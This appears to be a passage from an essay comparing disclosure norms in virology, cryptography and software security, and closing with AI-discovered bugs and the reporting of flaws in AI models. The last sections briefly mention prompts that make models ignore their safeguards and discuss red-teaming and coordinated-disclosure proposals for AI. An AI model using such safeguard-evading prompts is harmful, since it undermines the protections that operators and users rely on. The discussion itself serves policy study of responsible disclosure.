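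The COVID-19 pandemic made these rules a matter of national politics. Some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that a 2022 NSABB draft proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, since COVID-19 had killed a small share of those infected but spread so widely that it devastated the world. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that American oversight had been "evolving in real-time as new threats emerge".

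In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would send more studies to special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter control, gave the new policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the research under review.

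In May 2025, just as the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and to write stricter rules. The result was the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

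The policy bars federal funds for research that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The first five, which include greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, largely overlap with six of the Fink report's seven categories. The other two are making a population more susceptible to a pathogen and recreating an extinct one. Biologists proposed reviewing most of these experiments in 2004, and 22 years later the government refused to fund them if the possible consequences were grave enough. The funding ban on recreating extinct pathogens also covers the kind of work on the 1918 influenza virus that the NSABB had cleared for publication in 2005.

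Agencies may still fund a project that could lead to one of these outcomes, but only after a new review board, independent of the agency paying for the work, concludes that it falls outside the ban. The board's independence addresses Keim's old complaint about the lack of disinterested reviewers. Researchers must attest in writing whether their own proposals could lead to such an outcome, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

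Even some supporters of tighter control had doubts. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the article, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives her further objection that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps prevent and treat disease.

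The projects already suspended give critics some support. The NIH said that 40 projects halted in 2025 would stay suspended, and about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. The definition is broad enough to cover such work unless reviewers strictly apply the condition about serious consequences.

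### Whether scientists accepted the norm

The state took over deciding which experiments to do, but it left publication largely to scientists. Under the 2026 policy, journals "should consider" special review procedures for risky papers, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. A plan to reduce a project's risks can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. The policy doesn't order journals to reject or redact papers. It also doesn't cover most purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, although it applies once someone proposes to make them.

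In 2012, few of those involved wanted to extend withholding beyond extreme cases. The NSABB supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Scientists who accept that exception have accepted a kind of withholding norm, but one that would seldom apply. When the board applied it, Keim recalled, its decision was "universally panned". The authors and scientists who would not receive the data disliked the decision, and officials could not work out how to implement it.

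Researchers were more willing to pause experiments than to hide results. The 2012 moratorium had no legal force, yet it lasted about a year. The board's members cited a famous precedent for it. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. The NIH turned the idea into guidelines for the research it funded, and proposed replacing them only in August 2026, nearly 50 years later (NIH, 2026). In that case, state control made the scientists' rules last longer than a voluntary promise probably would have.

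Something similar may be happening with mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such microbes might evade immune systems and threaten most life on Earth, and argued against creating them. The 2026 policy rules out funding their creation, though some scientists consider a ban premature.

In the H5N1 case, by contrast, scientists neglected the voluntary system proposed in 2007, so the government had to improvise when the papers arrived. From then on, almost every new restriction was a condition of federal funding. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure, which can change behaviour without changing what people think proper. The best test of whether researchers' views changed would be how those without federal money behave. The policy only encourages institutions without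 federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and the White House acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Most leading AI labs are private companies, so a government that relied on research grants would have even less control over them.

### Restricted sharing after H5N1

Biologists have still withheld details voluntarily when they had a specific reason and a way to end the secrecy. In 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins did not appear to work against this one. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let the team publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, which authors normally put in a public database. The team intended to release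 the sequence once an effective treatment existed.

This was closer to coordinated disclosure in software than to the plan for the H5N1 papers, because a treatment would play the part of a software fix and nobody had to choose which foreign officials could see the data. But government scientists later showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, so the danger was much smaller than Arnon's team had thought. The sequence is now public, but while it was secret, few outsiders could check the claim that justified withholding it.

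A 2025 paper in *Science* came closer to what the NSABB had asked for. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In a project led by Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could alter toxins so that the software often missed them. They worked only on computers, without making any of the proteins. Before publishing, they told the makers of the screening software and helped them improve it, although the improved versions still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

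Wittmann and colleagues published their main findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and the organisation applies stricter conditions to the more hazardous material. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the service. The custodian, access rules and funding were therefore in place before the paper appeared, whereas the US government had tried to put all three together in a few months in 2012.

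Access to the Microsoft data was also easier to manage, because mainly specialists in DNA screening needed the data and they could wait for approval. Health officials in every country with infected poultry might have wanted details of the H5N1 mutations, and they would have needed them quickly if the virus had begun to spread between people.

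## Cryptography: voluntary review by the NSA and what became of it

American cryptographers also agreed to let an outside body, the National Security Agency (NSA), review sensitive papers before publication. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects the US government's own. It could judge such papers better than anyone else, but it had an interest in foreign codes staying weak.

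### Why open research worried the NSA

By the early 1950s the NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States, which lasted until about 1970. Then companies began selling encryption devices, banks began to worry about computer fraud, and university researchers took an interest.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. The paper described a way to avoid this, in which each person has two related keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the other key can read it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon built a working system, RSA. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is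 easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. An internal NSA history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), records that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified and that "now it was out in the open".

According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the U.S. government feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in the ones they already used, or learn something that endangered American codes. One published result could do damage for decades, because some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. The speaker at a classified NSA lecture in 1981, since released by the U.S. Department of Defense, thought academics were more likely to educate foreign targets than to expose American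 codes.

The NSA mainly feared that other people would protect their secrets better. Physicists in 1939 could agree that a German bomb would be a disaster even if they disagreed about secrecy, whereas a better cipher hurt the NSA but helped banks.

### A letter, secrecy orders and research grants

In July 1977, on the day Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work. He warned that articles and talks on encryption might break weapons export rules, which also covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

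Hellman had previously asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff would not say. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought that publishing was legal and said Stanford would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. The lawyer thought a professor could withstand a prosecution better than a student could, so Hellman presented their papers while they stood on the stage. At MIT, the inventors of RSA stopped distributing their paper, which about 7,000 people had requested, while lawyers considered the matter. They later resumed, and the government prosecuted nobody.

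The NSA also used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets defence agencies have a patent application kept secret. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under which he could go to prison for two years if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within months.

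*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) gives Inman's explanation of the two secrecy orders. He called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in print. He had approved the Seattle order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he believed that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". He also said nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal. The law therefore gave an inventor who feared secrecy a reason to publish instead of seeking a patent.

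The third means was research funding. In April 1977, two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. NSF lawyers had already looked for a legal basis for such a claim and found none. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals, but refused to accept objections without reasons. Reviewing proposals did not always let the NSA recognise dangerous work in advance. According to its internal history, it had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

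In August 1980, the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his new proposal. Inman phoned him the next day to say that the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman feared that the NSA might classify his results and called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". Inman had also written to the NSF about a proposal from Rivest.

The White House eventually decided that both the NSF and the NSA would fund cryptography. Adleman got his NSF grant that December, on condition that he let the foundation review any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest, who received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had agreed on different wording. MIT said it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. Its researchers were willing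 to inform the agency but did not want to give it control over publication.

Some authors were willing to go further. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee that authors had withheld three articles in three years because of the NSA. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had solved Germany's Enigma cipher machine before the Second World War. The agency told him only that publication "would hurt us". He agreed not to publish but said "I wanted a decent reason".

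### The Public Cryptography Study Group

An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law or try voluntary restraint. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control. The Justice Department had advised in May 1978 that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas, a view Inman disagreed with. The department thought prepublication review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards.

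He then set out to persuade researchers, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of a norm entrepreneur. He visited Stanford and Berkeley and gave the first press interview by an NSA director. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, gave him a platform by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the NSF funded. It first met in March 1980. Its nine members were two senior university administrators, the NSA's chief lawyer, an official of the professors' association, and representatives of five societies of engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society.

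The NSA's lawyer, Daniel Schwartz, asked the other members to accept provisionally that open publication could endanger national security, because he could not show them the evidence. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint, without deciding whether to recommend it. The House committee objected that the members were taking "unnameable threats" on faith and had not even seen the Justice Department's opinion. Deavours, who attended as an observer, complained that few of the members knew anything about cryptology.

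The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and in 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then say which subjects it wanted to see papers on. Authors would send the agency their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly, explaining "to the extent feasible" any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part, and they could ignore the advice if they did.

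Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told Congress that microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

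### How many papers it reviewed, and for how long

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, according to Wallerstein. The agency thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors. Cryptographers were then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the scheme may have covered a large part of the field.

The two-year trial was still running twelve years later. A report for the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (1994), found that the NSA had made few requests. The agency had suggested minor changes to some papers, and authors had sometimes agreed not to publish. The report found no lasting deterrent effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also described the scheme as still in effect, but its account of the results came from the ACM report.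 Neither gives totals for papers submitted, changed or withheld.

Corrigan-Gibbs, who interviewed Inman, writes instead that the scheme operated for a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Inman was recalling events long after he left the agency, so the reports of 1994 and 1996 are better evidence that the scheme still existed. He may well be right that it had stopped mattering. A voluntary procedure can formally remain in place while a shrinking share of authors use it, but no count of submissions after 1982 is available to show whether this happened.

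Wallerstein had noticed that cryptography was unusually easy to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, and most of them knew one another. It also had a competent agency to read their work and few troublesome papers. As the field grew, it stopped being small and close-knit. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, especially because journals and the agency reviewed manuscripts at the same time. Hellman saw another gap: researchers could give 100 talks before they submitted anything for publication. Breit's wartime committee could rely on a few journals to hold papers back, but the NSA depended on each author to send it a manuscript.

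### Open scrutiny as a rival norm

Meanwhile, cryptographers were developing a different idea of responsible behaviour. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs had argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Academic cryptographers further concluded that designers should publish their ciphers so that others could try to break them, and they came to trust ciphers that had survived many such attempts.

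The Data Encryption Standard (DES) strengthened their case. The US government proposed this cipher in 1975, based on an IBM design with changes the NSA had recommended. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA wanted 48-bit keys, IBM had intended 64-bit keys, and they compromised on 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key is 256 times faster than trying every 64-bit key. At the NSA's request, IBM also agreed to keep some of its design principles secret. Critics suspected that the agency had built a hidden weakness into the cipher.

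The critics were right that the DES key was too short, but probably wrong that the cipher had a hidden weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to the NSA's 1981 lecture, which was meant only for insiders, the agency knew no better attack than trying every key. Some of its changes appear to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, a method that compares how a cipher treats slightly different messages. Academics did not publish that method until about 1990. Secrecy kept a powerful technique from the public for some 15 years, but it also led critics to suspect that an improvement was sabotage.

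In 1981, the year the study group recommended its scheme, researchers held the first of the annual Crypto conferences in Santa Barbara. The following year they founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Cryptographers could now build careers by publishing ciphers and breaking one another's, while the NSA's scheme offered authors no comparable reward for withholding their work.

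Commercial demand, which grew slowly, also favoured openness. American exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $1.8 million in the 1979 fiscal year. In a study for the Commerce Department, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) counted more than two dozen firms offering equipment and expected the cost of adding strong encryption to hardware to become negligible within ten years. They advised the government not to use arms-export rules against scientific talks and papers. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES.

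In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys for use in authorised wiretaps. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. A panel of outside experts inspected Skipjack privately and found it apparently strong, but many cryptographers still distrusted a cipher they could not test themselves. Nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the plan, in large part because the government would keep copies of the keys. Matthew Blaze of AT&T then showed, using only public material, that users could sometimes defeat the feature that gave the police access.

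The government later adopted the cryptographers' norm. It opened a public contest in 1997 to replace DES, and cryptographers around the world spent two years attacking 15 candidates. The winner, designed by two Belgians, became AES. HAWK, which Claude Mythos Preview attacked, was a candidate in a later contest of the same kind.

Such contests cannot help with ciphers already in use. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of these ciphers, and the NSA then reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

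### Export controls in court

The government still controlled exports of encryption software. In the mid-1990s, most programs with keys longer than 40 bits counted as munitions, and exporting one required a licence. Officials treated posting a program online as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Under these rules, the State Department in 1994 allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but refused to allow the same code on a disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged the decision and lost in a federal district court in 1996. Prosecutors also spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad after its release in 1991. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

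Daniel Bernstein had more success. When he was a graduate student at Berkeley, the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the panel could do so. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

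By then the controls were loosening. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive rules. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review, and let people post publicly available source code if they notified officials. The lawsuits probably contributed, but so did years of lobbying by software companies, which complained that foreign competitors could sell products they could not.

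### What the NSA gained, and why its norm did not spread

The NSA had some reason for its fears. Inman told Congress in 1980 that its intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the United States to lose vital information, though outsiders could not check this. The voluntary scheme persuaded a few authors to withhold work, and any attack they kept secret may have been valuable. Inman later said that foreign governments had encrypted less of their traffic than he had feared. But he attributed this to a lack of demand for good encryption, so it is weak evidence that the scheme worked.

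The scheme also did much less harm than Davida had predicted. It did not become compulsory, and relations between the NSA and academics improved. When Shamir and his colleagues later received a secrecy order on a patent application, the NSA apparently helped get it lifted, and Shamir publicly thanked the agency. According to the 1981 lecture, academics' goodwill would matter more than laws or money.

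But voluntary review did not become a norm among cryptographers. Researchers who skipped it did not have to justify themselves to their colleagues. Those who took part did so out of goodwill towards the NSA, and new researchers had little reason to do the same.

One obstacle was the NSA's interest in the outcome. A request to withhold a paper might protect the country from a serious danger, or it might only make the agency's eavesdropping easier, and the agency usually could not explain which. The agency could also be wrong. In the 1981 lecture, the speaker listed the practical drawbacks of public-key cryptography and declined to accept it "as a wave of the future", but the technique now protects most internet traffic.

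Cryptographers also came to see openness as part of being a good cryptographer. The 1977 dispute made Hellman and his students famous for publishing despite a threat of prosecution. Hellman later regretted how he had decided to fight the NSA, telling Corrigan-Gibbs that he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right. Inman also changed his mind. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to companies.

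Finally, the NSA had no power over researchers abroad. Swiss firms had been selling cipher machines for decades, and the German mathematician Claus Schnorr patented a digital signature method similar to the one the NSA later designed for the US government. Even if every American author had followed the agency's advice, foreign governments could still have learned from work published elsewhere.

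## Software flaws: a norm of delayed disclosure that did spread

Security researchers have a norm, called coordinated disclosure, of delaying publication of a software flaw to allow time for a fix. It has spread much further than anything virologists or cryptographers agreed to. Someone who finds a flaw can usually explain why publishing it would be dangerous and when it would become safe, because attackers could use the flaw to break in and most of the danger ends once users have installed a fix. The NSA usually could not tell cryptographers either of these things about a paper.

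### How coordinated disclosure works

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set the best-known version of the rules. In the process Project Zero (2019) describes, the finder first writes privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software). The finder explains the flaw in technical detail and says when they will publish it. The vendor then checks the report, writes a fix (a patch) and releases it to users.

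Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If the patch came out in time, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it and then published its report. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published anyway, unless the vendor promised to release one within 14 more days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the limit was seven days. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts only five exceptions in 12 years. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which the team kept secret for 216 days.

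### From full disclosure to a deadline

In the 1990s, vendors often ignored private reports of flaws, so some researchers posted every detail on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice they called full disclosure. Supporters argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, so users needed to hear about it at once, and that publicity made vendors fix flaws faster. Opponents replied that full disclosure exposed users to attack before they could protect themselves.

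Two compromises appeared in 2000. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to respond. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, announced that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed.

Many researchers still let the vendor choose the disclosure date. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) complained that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while criminals found the same flaws. Tavis Ormandy, who co-wrote it, had recently angered Microsoft by publishing a Windows flaw days after reporting it. According to Dark Reading's *Google Seeks Redefinition Of 'Responsible Disclosure'*, another group of researchers named itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective and promised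 to publish everything it found.

Google's researchers objected to the term "responsible disclosure" because it made anyone who followed another policy look irresponsible. Microsoft soon began calling it "coordinated" disclosure. Finnemore and Sikkink had described the same kind of dispute over what to call female genital mutilation. Google also proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws, invited other researchers to adopt it, and said it expected them to hold Google's own products to the same standard.

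Google founded Project Zero in 2014 and gave it the 90-day deadline. Within months, the team published Windows flaws shortly before Microsoft was due to patch them. In *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015), Virus Bulletin sympathised with the policy but was uncomfortable with Google "unilaterally deciding what's best for the Internet". Google then added the 14-day extension and stopped publishing at weekends and on public holidays.

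Other institutions formalized the practice. The International Organization for Standardization published standards in 2013 and 2014 on how vendors should handle and disclose flaws. The US government later required its civilian agencies to have disclosure policies, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes. Vendors also began paying for private reports. Netscape offered a "bug bounty" in 1995, and Slashdot's *Google Up Ante For Disclosure Rules, Increases Bug Bounty* (2010) reported that Google had raised its reward for flaws in Chrome to $3,133.70, apparently to keep up with Mozilla.

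### Entrepreneurs, critical actors and the tipping point

CERT and Google's researchers were the main promoters of the norm. Google gave its team salaries, publicity and enough legal and commercial backing to publish over another large company's objections. It also made software that other people could examine, so it was subject to the rule it was promoting. The NSA, by contrast, had asked cryptographers for restraint without accepting any comparable obligation.

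The critical actors were the large vendors, because nobody else could patch their products. According to Schoen (2022), Microsoft, Apple and Google itself received nearly two-thirds of the 376 reports that Project Zero made under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 93.4 per cent of the 376 reported flaws by the time he wrote.

Vendors had been much slower without deadlines. Project Zero says that Google's researchers let vendors set the timing for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google (2015) reported that, with deadlines, vendors had fixed 85 per cent of the team's first 154 patched bugs within 90 days. From February 2015 to July 2025, they fixed about 85 per cent of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 12 per cent during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures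 probably overstate the overall improvement in software security, since the team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without deadlines.

Nobody has counted how many researchers set deadlines, so the tipping point is hard to date. Private reporting was already the more common practice in 2010, but Google wrote that year that there was "no particular consensus" on which policy was safest. In 2021, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* called coordinated disclosure the consensus position, although people still argued about timing. The norm had clearly passed that point by 2026, when Anthropic began reporting large numbers of flaws and started with a 90-day limit. Anthropic had taken no part in the earlier disputes, and its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, simply states an aim to follow the industry's norms.

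### Why it spread

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, describes the norm as an exchange in which researchers gave maintainers a valuable discovery and time to fix the flaw, and in return expected a quick reply and public credit. Researchers therefore lost little by withholding their findings. The H5N1 researchers, by contrast, faced losing credit for years of work and had no date on which they could publish the rest.

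The 90-day delay also gave the vendor time to write a patch, and the researcher could check whether it had done so. Vendors who missed the deadline faced embarrassment and angry customers. When the NSA held back a paper, nobody had a similar task to finish, so the agency had no reason to let the secrecy end.

A holdout does less damage here than in fission research. Someone who publishes a flaw without delay exposes the users of one product, but the vendor can still patch it. Other researchers can keep reporting their own discoveries privately. The norm can therefore work when many researchers follow it and some don't.

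The deadline requires researchers to publish some flaws that attackers can still use. Project Zero argues that this hardly helps attackers, because a typical report covers only one of several flaws they would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to do the remaining work could usually find another way in. This argument was plausible when the work took scarce expertise, but AI models can now do much of it.

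### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". One of the Brown University students who copied the model objected that software researchers often waited only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Both were comparing AI research to software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison was sound. They considered only how publishing science affects deliberate misuse, and left out its other benefits.

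Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. The first two factors in the table apply to both sides, and the other three only to defence. The AI example is voice cloning, which criminals had already used to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone.

| Factor | Meaning | A flaw in a program | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
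| Counterfactual possession | Whether people would get the knowledge without the publication | Attackers may well find the flaw themselves | Some states could develop it, but many fraudsters could not |
| Absorption and application capacity | Whether people can understand the knowledge and have what they need to use it | Attackers may need further flaws, while the vendor knows its own code | A ready-made tool needs little skill, while victims gain little from the method |
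| Resources for finding solutions | How many more people or organisations will work on a defence after publication | The vendor has engineers and a clear responsibility | Researchers may build detectors, but nobody is responsible for telephone trust |
| Availability of effective solutions | Whether a good defence exists | A patch usually removes the flaw | Detection may fail, and people need to recognise one another by voice |
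| Cost of spreading the solution | How hard it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it | Automatic updates can reach users quickly | Companies and families would have to change their habits |

If a researcher doesn't publish a finding, attackers can still discover it themselves or learn it from one another. They might also get it from another scientist's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that possibility, because if everyone assumed somebody else would publish anyway, nobody would withhold anything. The two suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, which amounts to choosing a norm.

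How much a publication helps people with attack or defence depends on whether they read and understand it, how much of the necessary knowledge it contains, and whether knowledge useful for one purpose is also useful for the other. A centrifuge design, for example, can help a country make a nuclear weapon but not a better bunker. Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on whether researchers release a paper, code or a trained model.

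A flaw in a physical device can lack a patch. In 2003 Matthew Blaze, who had found the weakness in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had behaved normally by the standards of computer security.

The analogy with software fails most clearly on the deadline. Ninety days gives a vendor time to write a patch, but 90 days after a lab discovers how to clone voices, people will still trust a familiar voice on the telephone. There is no vendor to warn, and waiting longer would not necessarily produce a defence. Automated detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* found that after discarding the Grover articles its detector caught, the remaining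 ones were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens. Their distinction between the two fields is still useful for AI that finds software flaws. Anthropic can use coordinated disclosure for each bug that Claude finds, because a maintainer can patch it. No patch can remove the general ability to find bugs, so the company separately limited access to Claude Mythos Preview.

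### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI models also have flaws, such as prompts that make them ignore their safeguards. In 2021 machine learning researchers mostly published such attacks without warning anyone, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. Software security's institutions were not ready to handle flaws in AI models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* gives the example of a weakness that the firm Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT issued a public note about the weakness, but it never received an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws.

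Proposals made in 2025 would adapt those institutions to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and coordination centres that would send each report to everyone affected. A company could, for example, subscribe to reports about the models it uses. Such centres matter because one attack can work on several companies' models, and the finder may not know whom to tell.

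*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 64 per cent had a channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients seldom passed reports on to other developers. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a form that can send one report to several developers and public databases.

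This makes reporting easier but does not give researchers the leverage that Project Zero got from its deadline. Anthropic asks outsiders who find flaws in its systems to keep them confidential until it gives written permission to publish. But when Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it sets the publication date itself. Its terms for outsiders are closer to the vendor-controlled timing that Google's researchers gave up because fixes took too long.

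### The flood of AI-found bugs

Coordinated disclosure was based on the assumption that serious flaws were hard to find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been published that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft alone fixed 622 in its monthly update in July.

According to Anthropic's published figures, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including some that no outside firm had checked, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were recent, so the share patched will probably rise, but finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. While Anthropic was checking and reporting its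 first Firefox bug, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

Maintainers have to decide whether each report describes a real danger. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. At first he received AI-generated reports about functions that did not exist. He ended curl's bug bounty in February 2026. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the reports then became accurate but kept coming, and each took hours or days to assess. Many described ordinary bugs that posed no security risk, and different people using the same tools reported the same bugs.

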